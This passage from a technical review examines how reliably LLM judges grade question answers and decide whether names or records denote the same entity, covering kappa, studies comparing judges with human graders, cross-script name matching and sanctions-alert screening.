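3. So *p*ₑ = 0.68.
4. κ = (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75.

In this example, the judge and the person both accept 76 answers and both reject 16. Each accepts four of the other eight, which the other rejects. The judge therefore accepts four of the 20 answers that the person rejects, so its specificity is only 80%, even though the two agree on 92% of the answers.

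The same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84 if each grader accepted half the answers, and 0.56 if each accepted 90%. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare unless the tested models were about equally accurate.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors raise or lower the score. The judge in the example gives the tested model exactly the right score, because its four false matches cancel its four missed matches. The judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* had almost the same kappa, 0.74, but its score was ten points too low. Evaluators also need the judge's sensitivity and specificity to work out how far off a score is.

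### Recent comparisons with people

Pan and colleagues, in a study published in August 2026, report the highest agreement between an LLM judge and human graders. Their 1,094 questions concern obscure facts on which sources disagree. Mother Teresa's birth date, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910, and a model gets full credit only if it gives both dates. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three graduate students graded answers from four leading models by the same rules.

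| Model that wrote the answers | Full credit from people | Full credit from judge | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 92.8% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | 90.1% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | 92.6% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | 93.4% | 0.88 |

The judge in Pan and colleagues' study ranked the four models in the same order as the students did. It was slightly too generous to all four and most generous to its own answers, by 2.0 points, but a single case like this could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues don't report how many answers the students graded, so the margin of error is unknown. The right-or-wrong judge that Feng and colleagues tested mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers.

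Ho and colleagues give results by type of answer. They drew 200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets, collected answers from eight models, and then dropped 39 questions whose gold answers were wrong. This left 161 questions and 1,288 answers. One of two annotators, both authors of the paper, graded each answer.

The measure is the Pearson correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades. For right-or-wrong grades, it is similar to kappa and equals it when both graders accept the same share of answers. The best of the three judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, averaged 0.85 across the eight models, compared with 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1.

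| Type of answer | Answers | Questions | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Number | 336 | 42 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 58 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 160 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 30 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 9 | 0.35 |

The number of questions matters because eight answers to one question tend to be right or wrong for the same reason. The perfect result for dates is based on two questions, and the poor result for jobs is based on nine. Jobs are hard to grade because people often have several. When asked which profession two film-makers shared, a model listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer, but the gold answer was "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the annotator rejected it.

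Grading was worse for places than for names, possibly because a place can be a town, a region or a country, and a judge must decide how precise an answer has to be. With only 30 questions, though, the difference may be due to chance.

All these correlations probably overstate how well the judge would do in practice, because Ho and colleagues removed almost a fifth of the questions for having a wrong gold answer. In an ordinary evaluation those questions remain, and a judge that follows a wrong gold answer gives wrong grades.

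### Different grades for different writers

A Qwen judge's grades correlated with human grades at 0.95 on answers from one small Llama model, but at 0.72 on answers from Mixtral 8x7B. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on which model wrote the answers, which is a problem for anyone using the judge to compare models.

Belmadani and colleagues compared four LLM judges with a physician. They had five small models answer 100 open-ended questions from a French medical dataset, and the physician decided whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to the gold answer. The table shows how many of each model's 100 answers the physician and each judge accepted. The counts and kappas are calculated from the published precision and recall.

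| Model that wrote the answers | Average length (characters) | Physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 80B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 |
| Gemma 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 |
| LLaMA 13B, adapted to medicine | 121 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 |
| Qwen 4B, adapted to medicine | 296 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
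| **Accepted, of 500** | | 150 | 63 | 101 | 130 | 207 |
| **Agreement with physician** | | | 76.6% | 76.2% | 77.6% | 71.8% |
| **Kappa** | | | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

A program that rejected every answer would have agreed with the physician 70% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did less than seven percentage points better. It accepted only 48 of the 150 answers that the physician considered equivalent. Its specificity was 96%, so it rarely accepted an answer that the physician rejected.

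The LLM judges' errors affected the medical LLaMA model more than the medical Qwen model. The physician accepted 29 answers from the LLaMA model and 15 from the Qwen model, while GPT-5.1 accepted 9 and 10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 7 and 11. Both LLM judges therefore scored the Qwen model slightly higher, reversing the physician's ranking. Belmadani and colleagues suggest that these judges tend to reject very short answers, and the LLaMA model's answers were by far the shortest.

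The physician graded generously, which weakens this evidence against the judges. One question asked how to perform an indirect laryngoscopy, a throat examination. The gold answer named a mirror and a flexible viewing instrument. The physician accepted a long reply that told the doctor to position an otoscope, an instrument for examining ears, and have the patient make sounds. A judge could reasonably reject that reply. A second clinician checked only ten of the 500 grades and disagreed with one.

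Another medical study, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), found higher agreement (a kappa of 0.65) when it compared the judge DeepSeek V4 Pro with six medical experts, who each graded 200 open-ended answers. The experts tended to look for errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the judge relied more on shared wording with the gold answer and often missed errors of context. Relying on shared wording would be risky with names, since the names of two different people can share most of their words.

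A judge might also favour its own answers. Ho and colleagues counted the cases where a model accepted its own answer but six other judges all rejected it. These cases made up less than 1% of the answers that failed exact match for three of four models, and 5.8% for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. That model accepted its own "Ralph Vaughan Williams" where the gold answer was "Ravel", and "Abigail" as Abigail's nickname where the gold answer was "Abby". Both errors are obvious to a human, so they probably reflect a weak judge more than a subtle preference for its own style.

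### Small judges and large ones

Evaluators often use a small judge to save money. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, with a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. Their judgements differed by only 1.4% on average. Where they differed, the smaller judge was usually stricter and was especially likely to reject rewordings that were not obvious.

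An unfamiliar alias is a rewording of that kind. A small model has also memorised fewer facts, so it may fail to link two names for the same person. Small judges therefore seem likely to miss more matches between names, but the comparison didn't test names separately. It also didn't compare either judge with people, so the larger one was not necessarily right.

Larger judges sometimes reject correct answers that smaller judges accept. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), GPT-5 and two Qwen models graded answers to questions about medical images and disagreed on 55 answers. GPT-5 rejected 27 of these that both Qwen judges accepted, and a human expert agreed with the Qwen judges on 23 of the 27. One of the Qwen judges had only 4 billion parameters.

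Other small judges accept too many answers. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, accepted 409 of the 500 French medical answers. Belmadani and colleagues then trained it on 184 graded examples, which raised its agreement with the physician from 47% to 71% but also raised the number of equivalent answers it missed from three to 55, out of 150. Mistral 7B gave higher scores than Qwen 2.5 72B in all 32 combinations of dataset and answering model that Ho and colleagues tried. It also agreed less with their annotators.

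An evaluator can't predict from a judge's size which kind of error it will make. Switching to a cheaper judge could lower or raise every score, and the evaluator has to grade some answers by hand to find out which.

### Grading the same answer ten times

Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the SimpleQA grader without grading a large sample by hand. They collected answers from several models, had the grader judge each answer ten times at a temperature of 2.0, and read the answers whose grades varied most.

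Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its output. The model chooses output *i*, which has raw score *zᵢ*, with probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Raising *T* from the normal value of 1 to 2 replaces the odds between two grades with their square root, so odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "correct" fall to about 10 to 1. The chance that at least one of ten gradings differs from the favoured grade then rises from about 10% to about 62%. Repeated grading at the higher temperature can therefore reveal uncertainty that would usually go unnoticed.

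Four kinds of answer confused the judge:

- **Correct answers with additions.** A question asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949. The model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950, which conflicts with the question.
- **Approximate numbers.** A model said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, and the gold answer was 200.
- **Claims that the information cannot be found.** Asked for the full name of the footballer Juan Guzmán, a model replied that it could find no such player.
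- **Soft refusals.** Asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, a model said only that it was a very long time.

The judge was inconsistent about whether answers with additions or approximate numbers were correct, and about whether soft refusals and answers with missing information counted as attempts.

Haas and colleagues then revised the prompt, which had required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. They replaced this rule with a range for each question, which allows no error for small counts, about 1% for most medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. The judge now ignores additions unless they contradict the gold answer, and marks a reply as not attempted if it names several candidates without choosing one. The new prompt also has more examples of evasive replies and is 17% longer.

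Grading rules can change a score noticeably. When Haas and colleagues added ranges to the numeric gold answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

Allowing additions that don't contradict the gold answer might cause a new error with names. If the question is about a Khalid Mehmood from Lahore and the gold answer is just "Khalid Mehmood", the judge may accept "Khalid Mehmood of Attock", who is a different man.

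Repeated grading cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time. If a model answered with a different person named Hyun Won Chung, the judge would probably accept the name as a misspelling of "Hyung Won Chung" in all ten gradings, and nobody would review the answer. Haas and colleagues did not report how often grades from either version of the prompt match human grades, so the test shows where the old prompt was unclear, but not how many errors remain with the new one.

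### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the most extreme case of a consistent but biased judge. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. The judges chose the better of two replies to the same request, rather than comparing an answer with a gold answer, and the researchers compared these choices with existing labels.

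Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it was given the same pair in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two replies, which should not matter, it changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs. A judge that grades one candidate answer can't have this order bias, but it can have other consistent biases, such as rejecting short answers.

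The audit also measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In JudgeBench, the task is to pick which of two replies is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a chosen reply with a rejected one.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
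| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. For MT-Bench that can be only a small part of the explanation. From the definition of kappa,

*p*ₒ − κ = *p*ₑ (1 − *p*ₒ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because a judge can choose the first reply, the second, or a tie. With raw agreement of 85%, the kappa formula gives a gap of 7.5 points between raw agreement and kappa, far less than 39. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

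Kappa's correction for chance is easier to interpret on JudgeBench, because random guessing would be right about half the time. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels on 66% of pairs, but its kappa was only 0.28. It ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. How well a judge predicts which reply people will like is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognises a correct one. Neither benchmark tests whether a judge can match a name to a gold answer.

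### How much of this evidence concerns names

None of these studies isolates name variation. Ho and colleagues come closest, with 464 answers to questions about names and 240 to questions about places. But they sorted answers by question wording, so most questions beginning with "who" count as name questions. The category therefore mixes answers that repeat the gold name, answers that use another name for the right person, and answers that name somebody else. The correlation of 0.86 for the whole category doesn't show how the judge handles aliases.

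The other studies include names only incidentally. The answers Pan and colleagues print are mostly dates, amounts and short descriptions, and the French and Polish studies are about medicine. Kamalloo and colleagues counted aliases separately among the failures of exact match, but not among those of LLM judges.

A judge can have high overall agreement and still grade difficult names poorly. If 5% of the answers in a test use an unusual alias or another script, and the judge gets half of those wrong, its overall agreement falls by only 2.5 points. That is less than the difference between the best and worst of the four models Pan and colleagues compared.

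## How well LLMs decide whether two names or records denote one entity

Researchers in record linkage give a model two names, or two records, and ask whether both denote the same entity. This task is narrower than grading, but it isolates the problem of different spellings, scripts and aliases.

### What an F1 score leaves out

The largest public test uses the sanctions records that Smith and colleagues collected. OpenSanctions, which combines 293 sanctions lists and registers into one database, employs analysts who compare pairs of records and merge those that describe the same person or company. Their decisions serve as the correct labels. The analysts see only pairs that a program has proposed because the records share part of a name, an identity number or some other feature, so most of the non-matches are records that look alike, such as those of the two men named Khalid Mehmood.

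Smith and colleagues compared LLMs with OpenSanctions' rule-based program, which weighs 18 features such as name similarity and matching dates. They told each LLM to look for conflicts between the records, treat missing fields as normal, and answer "same entity" unless it found a conflict. They measured performance mainly by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity.

The rule-based program had an F1 score of 91.3%, and the best LLM, GPT-4o, had 99.0%. But 76.9% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that accepted every pair would score 87.0%. F1 also ignores correctly rejected pairs, so it is a poor measure of specificity. The table adds two error rates calculated from the published results.

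| Matcher | F1 | True matches missed | True non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 95.2% | 1.0% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 97.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same F1 but make opposite errors. Out of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 Nano makes 68 false matches and misses 8 matches, while Opus 4.5 makes 6 false matches and misses 61. If they graded answers with these error rates, GPT-5 Nano would greatly inflate a weak model's score, and Opus 4.5 would lower a strong model's.

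The rule-based program accepts 62% of non-matches partly by design. OpenSanctions set a low threshold so that analysts would see nearly every possible match.

Analysts did not need to judge 33.6% of the pairs. When they merge two records of a politician, the database automatically merges the records that link the politician to a post, and the collection counts each of these automatic merges as another matching pair. These pairs can raise F1 and sensitivity but don't affect specificity. If Opus 4.5 got all of them right, it missed about 14% of the matches that analysts did judge.

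Some of the differences between models are also uncertain. GPT-5.2 Pro judged only 800 pairs, fewer than 200 of which were non-matches. It accepted about ten of those as matches, too few to show that it is worse than GPT-4o. The analysts sometimes had incomplete evidence, so a few apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

Smith and colleagues found that the LLMs erred mainly by missing matches between names in different scripts and by treating small clerical differences, such as a date that was off by one, as proof that two records described different people. The prompt's instruction to look for conflicts probably encouraged the errors over dates.

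### Easy non-matches and a simple rule

A test with easy non-matches can make a crude method look as good as an LLM. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a word-overlap rule on Abt-Buy, a benchmark that pairs products from two shops' catalogues. Half of the 2,194 pairs were true matches, and the rest were products paired at random. The rule divided the number of words two product names shared by the number of different words across both names, and accepted the pair if the result was at least 0.2. Its F1 was 0.950, compared with 0.948 for GPT-4o-mini.

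The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Shrestha chose the threshold that worked best on the same benchmark. Random pairs also rarely share many words, so the rule had few chances to make a false match. Shrestha cites another study of the same catalogues in which non-matches outnumbered matches by about eight to one and an LLM's F1 was only 0.849.

The rule and the LLM scored almost the same but made different mistakes. The rule alone was right on 67 pairs, the LLM alone was right on 64, and both were wrong on 41. If a person settled the 131 disagreements correctly, only those 41 errors would remain. The LLM did better on pairs whose descriptions shared few words, and the rule did better on pairs that shared a product code but little else.

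Shrestha tried to fix the LLM's errors by telling it to give more weight to product codes. In a trial on 67 earlier errors and 50 other pairs, the new prompt corrected 28 errors and introduced one. On all 2,194 pairs, however, it lowered sensitivity from 90.2% to 84.6% and F1 to 0.914. The old prompt had got more than half of the trial pairs wrong, so the trial could show many improvements but few of the new errors. Anyone who revises a grading prompt after reading its mistakes could be misled in the same way.

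LLMs have a clearer advantage when a match depends on outside knowledge. Shrestha also took 500 software listings, swapped the manufacturer's name in about half of them, and asked GPT-4o-mini to find the errors. The LLM scored an F1 of 0.833, compared with 0.721 for a rule that looked for the manufacturer's name in the product title. The LLM matched "SYMC Backup Exec" to Symantec, whose stock ticker was SYMC. But it accepted wrong names when it could not identify the real publisher. In a test of obscure facts, an LLM judge might likewise accept a plausible name because it cannot rule that name out.

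### The same people in another script

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that can match two names in Latin letters can still match them in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The test used 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each pair links a well-known name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname of the same person, such as George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans. The models therefore needed to know who the people were, as well as how to read their names.

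For each matching pair, Gopal and colleagues made a non-matching pair, nearly always using another person with the same occupation. They paired Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon, for example. They asked the models whether the two names belonged to one person, wording the question three ways. They also changed the script of the names without changing the question. The table gives the results for questions in Marathi.

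| Model | Same-person pairs accepted: Latin | Same-person pairs accepted: Devanagari | Different-person pairs rejected: Latin | Different-person pairs rejected: Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 8.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.1% | 14.3% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.0% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96.6% | 91.8% | 34.1% | 25.2% |

Qwen rejected almost every pair and Gemma accepted almost every pair, so neither was useful for this task in Marathi. Qwen would still score well if tested only on different-person pairs, as would Gemma if tested only on same-person pairs. Sarvam-M, a model adapted to Indian languages, was the most balanced. When Gopal and colleagues asked it in English about the Devanagari names, it accepted 82.7% of same-person pairs and rejected 97.2% of different-person pairs. The language of the grading prompt can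 therefore matter as much as the script of the answer.

Hard aliases cannot fully explain Qwen's failure. In 154 of the pairs, the two Latin names were more than 80% alike. Qwen accepted only 32.1% of these pairs when they were written in Latin letters and 10.8% when written in Devanagari, so it rejected many pairs that a simple string comparison would have accepted.

One possible fix is to convert every name to Latin letters first. Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic methods, and none reliably helped Qwen. The methods produced "imdira gamdhi" for Indira Gandhi and "jorja iliyata" for George Eliot, and reproduced the usual spelling of fewer than one name in twenty. Replacing the Devanagari with the usual Latin spelling restored the better results. The benefit seems to come from familiar spelling, which automatic transliteration often doesn't produce.

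An evaluator is most likely to see a gold answer in Latin letters and a candidate answer in another script. In English, Qwen accepted 66.0% of same-person pairs when the first name was in Latin letters and the second in Devanagari, compared with 56.3% when both were in Latin letters. However, it was more likely to accept pairs in general and no better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

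Developers can also train a model specifically to match names. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) report in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* that LLMs often struggle with the ambiguity of Indian identity records. They trained an LLM to split names into their parts and then match them. The fantasy sports company Dream11 now uses the system to check customers' identities.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

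A model can make bad decisions about names even when it has most of the information it needs. Before Qwen answers, it scores both "yes" and "no". It accepts a pair if the margin, which is the "yes" score minus the "no" score, is above zero.

Suppose three matching pairs have margins of −1, −2 and −3, and three non-matching pairs have margins of −5, −6 and −7. The model rejects all six, so its sensitivity is zero. Yet every matching pair has a higher margin than every non-matching pair, so adding 4 to each margin would make all six decisions correct.

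Researchers measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Gopal and colleagues found an extreme case in Malayalam, a south Indian language with its own script. Qwen accepted only 5.3% of 374 same-person pairs, but its AUROC was 0.925. For the Devanagari names, they looked for a single constant to add to every margin. They chose it on one set of pairs and tested it on another 120 matching pairs and their non-matching counterparts, averaging the margins over several versions of each question:

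| Marathi questions, Devanagari names | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 5.8% | 0.8% | 52.5% |
| After adding the constant | 80.8% | 5.0% | 87.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Using a single constant recovered most of the lost matches without further training, but it also increased false matches. With a stricter constant that kept false matches at 1.2%, Qwen accepted only 31.2% of same-person pairs, counting each version of the question separately.

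Changing the threshold would fix only part of the problem, because ranking was also somewhat worse in the native scripts than in Latin letters. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was lower by 0.037 for Marathi questions on the full set and by 0.065 for Malayalam.

The non-matching pairs also made ranking easier than it might be in practice, because the two people in each pair shared an occupation but usually didn't have similar names. A simple classifier that used only spelling features reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the 120 test items. When Gopal and colleagues chose non-matching names that looked more alike, its accuracy fell to 79.6%. The accuracy of another classifier, which used Qwen's internal state, fell only from 92.5% to 90.8%. The model therefore holds information about the names beyond their spelling, but leaves much of it unused in its answers.

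The evaluator can't see this problem if an LLM judge returns only "correct" or "incorrect". If the evaluator can obtain the margin, or ask for a score from 0 to 100, they can use hand-graded pairs to test whether a different threshold would work better. The best threshold may differ between scripts, so they would need graded pairs in each.

### Clearing sanctions alerts

When a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, a bank's software raises an alert. An analyst then either clears the customer or escalates the case to an investigator. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested whether newer LLMs could do the analyst's part, and registered the hypotheses and tests before running the models.

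Huyut used 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists and invented 12,200 customer records, 1,200 of which represented listed people. A third of those 1,200 used the person's exact name or a listed alias, and the rest used a realistic variation, such as a typing error, a different word order or a Turkish spelling. Half of the 1,200 also had a small error in the date of birth. The other 11,000 records represented people who were not on the lists, including some with a listed person's name but a different date of birth, and some with a listed person's date of birth but a different surname.

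The string comparison that raised the alerts found every listed person who appeared under an exact name or a listed alias, but only 69.0% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". It found 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. Adding a language model that compares numerical representations of names increased these figures to 74.0% and 96.0%.

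If the software never raises an alert for a person, no later stage can recover the match. An evaluation would lose correct answers in the same way if a program rejected those that looked too different from the gold answer and sent only the rest to an LLM judge. It is safer to let string comparison accept obvious matches, as Zhang and colleagues did with their lists, and send all other answers to the judge.

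For each alert, the LLMs received both records and a written policy. They could clear a customer only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly different. Under this policy, alternative spellings, changes in word order and small date errors did not count as differences. For comparison, Huyut used a rule that applied the policy on dates exactly but could not judge names any further. The table covers the alerts that the string comparison raised by itself.

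| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | The same, without 21 faulty cases | Innocent people escalated, of 1,653 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0% | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 206 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 7 |

All three LLMs escalated fewer innocent people than the date rule did: DeepSeek 31% fewer, Qwen 71% and Gemma 98%. They did so mainly by telling similar-looking surnames apart, which the rule could not do.

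The models missed listed people for different reasons. DeepSeek missed 21, and in 18 of these cases it treated a date as a conflict. Nearly all of its misses involved small date errors that should have been ignored under the policy. Gemma missed 17, and in 11 of them it treated a variant of the name as a different name. Qwen missed 24. In 17 of those, it correctly described the name and date as compatible but still cleared the person, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would have found nothing wrong.

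DeepSeek made the same mistake that Smith and colleagues found in earlier models, even though the prompt explicitly forbade it. The models described the date's status correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, but a few lines of code can do this without error. Huyut suggests having a program compare the dates and a model judge only the names, though nobody has yet tested that combination on these data.

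### An error in the data that reversed the result

Huyut decided in advance to call a model safe if its miss rate for listed people was at most two percentage points above the date rule's, allowing for sampling error. All three models passed. But the date rule missed 1.8% of listed people when it should have missed none, because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date.

Huyut traced the misses to the program that generated the fictional customers. The program was supposed to introduce small date errors by changing one digit of the day. When the change produced an impossible or very late day, the program used the 18th instead, so a birth date on the 30th could become the 18th. Under the policy that was a real conflict, so clearing the customer was correct, but the answer key counted it as a miss.

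The fault affected 21 customers. It counted the rule as wrong for following the policy and the models as right for escalating people they should have cleared. With those customers excluded, the rule missed nobody, and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper limits of the 95% intervals for the difference were 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, so no model passed the safety test.

Huyut made this second analysis after seeing the results, without generating corrected customers or rerunning the models. The correction is still convincing, because the cause is known and accounts for every miss by the rule. The pilot also contained two faulty customers, and the rule missed 1.8% there too, but nobody investigated. When a method that should be perfect makes mistakes, the evaluator should check the answer key before comparing anything with it.

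The 21 faulty cases were fewer than 2% of the listed customers, but they reversed the conclusion because the errors Huyut wanted to measure were just as rare.

### When the judge sees another system's verdict

An evaluator may also use an LLM to check another system's decisions. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 in this role. The models judged pairs of entities across two pairs of general-knowledge databases and one pair of medical vocabularies.

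Each judge saw the names, properties and relationships of two entities and another system's verdict of "match" or "non-match". It rated the verdict from 0 to 10. One prompt gave the judge eight steps to follow and told it to use only the evidence provided, while a shorter prompt asked only for a rating. A third prompt left out the verdict and asked the judge how likely the two entities were to be the same.

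Ravideshik and Kejriwal isolated the effect of the verdict by reversing it and leaving everything else unchanged. With the detailed prompt, the rating changed by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and the data. It changed most often for Claude Opus 4.7.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out that a judge can be right to change its rating a lot when the verdict is reversed. If the original verdict was right, the reversed one is wrong, and a good judge should lower its rating. The direction of the change is therefore more informative. They counted a judge as following the verdict if its rating fell when "match" became "non-match", or rose when "non-match" became "match". If half of the original verdicts are "match", half are "non-match", and all are right, a good judge lowers every rating and so appears to follow the verdict in half of the pairs.

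Most results were near or below 50%, which is consistent with judging from the evidence. The clearest exception was one system's verdicts on two databases with nearly identical names, which the judges followed in 70% to 80% of pairs when given the short prompt. A visible verdict can therefore influence a judge, perhaps most when names give little help.

Hiding the verdict often appeared to improve discrimination. AUROC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 with the verdict visible, but with it hidden reached 0.98 to 1.00 on general-knowledge pairs from one system and 0.93 to 0.95 on medical pairs. On the databases with nearly identical names, however, the judges performed at about chance on the other system's pairs even with the verdict hidden.

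Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the values below 0.5 to mean that judges rated wrong verdicts above right ones. Their other figures cast doubt on that reading. In one set of general-knowledge pairs, the system's "match" verdicts should have been right about 80% of the time. Its "non-match" verdicts were on random pairs, so nearly all of them should have been right. Overall, about 90% of the verdicts in that set were probably correct.

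A judge that approved nearly all the verdicts should then have had a precision of about 90%, but the published precision is about 50%, which is the share of "match" verdicts in the sample. The calculation therefore seems to have compared "match" verdicts with "non-match" verdicts, instead of right verdicts with wrong ones. If so, a low AUROC would mean only that the judges rated "non-match" verdicts higher, many of which were easy and correct.

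A separate comparison with people also suggests that the judges were better than the low figures imply. Ravideshik and Kejriwal each rated 102 pairs without seeing the other's ratings. With the detailed prompt, the judges' ratings had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with theirs, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest. The two wrote the paper, so they are not independent raters, but their ratings agreed closely with each other.

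The hidden-verdict prompt also changed the task from reviewing a decision to making one, so the experiment cannot show how much of any improvement came from removing the verdict. Hiding the verdict also does not always help. In one pair, the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the film series had the same name and director in the databases. The judge rated the correct "non-match" verdict only 3 out of 10. When the verdict was hidden, it decided that the two were the same, with a confidence of 8 out of 10.

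OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a practical setup in which one LLM decides whether two records match, another looks for reasons to distrust that decision, and people review the pairs on which the two LLMs disagree. For checking grades, it is probably safer to have the second LLM decide before it sees the first grade, because any disagreement then cannot come from its reaction to that grade.

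### Bare names and fuller records

A judge given only a name is likely to be less accurate than one given a full record with dates, addresses and identity numbers.

In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested five systems on the names of people from the medieval Mongol world, which appear in many languages and spellings. The systems had to decide whether two names denoted the same person, first from the names alone and then with descriptions from historical sources. The descriptions raised accuracy by 13 to 94 percentage points, depending on the system.

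Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, such as two women recorded as Oghul Qaimish. With only the names, the five systems got none of the 25 decisions right. With the descriptions, they got 24 right and declined to answer one. No judge could have done well on these pairs from names alone, so the failures were due more to missing information than to poor judgment.

Names can make a judge less accurate. Chen and Zhang found that the small model Qwen3 8B correctly separated ten pairs of people when given only their descriptions, but wrongly merged them when it also saw their similar names. But names helped with the medical entities that Ravideshik and Kejriwal used. When they replaced the names in true matches with anonymous labels, ratings fell by more than two points in 18% to 69% of pairs, probably because the two vocabularies had little else in common.

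A similar weakness appears with place names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) presents a program that combines string comparison with language models. The program failed on only 46 of 2,000 voters who had changed address. On a database of place names, nearly all of its misses came from a task that supplied only the name, where the two versions shared neither letters nor context.

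LLMs can still do well on bare names when the variation is simple. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), working at the US Federal Reserve, compared LLMs with string-matching methods on 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses. They used GPT-4o to help write two similar versions of each, one that should match and one that should not. For "Havin Bank Limited", the match was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the non-match was "Haven Banking Co.". On average, four large LLMs made 92% fewer false matches than the best string-matching method and found 11% more true ones.

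Allen and Hatfield labelled the names in that test according to how they had altered them, and no register confirms that the altered names belong to different organisations. In real data, "Haven Banking Co." might be a misspelling of the same bank's name. They also left out people's names, because sanctions lists contain many transliterations. The 92% reduction therefore applies to abbreviations and small spelling changes, and may not extend to the names that are hardest for LLMs to match.

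A question-answering test lies somewhere between bare names and full records, because the question provides no separate information about the person named in the candidate answer. If that name differs from the gold answer, the judge must rely on spelling and background knowledge. It has no second date of birth to compare, so a conflicting date can't expose a false match and a clerical error in the date can't cause a missed one.

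### Older models and current ones

The newest proprietary model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.7, and the open models in Huyut's study were current in November 2026. Most of the other results come from models that are older, smaller or both.

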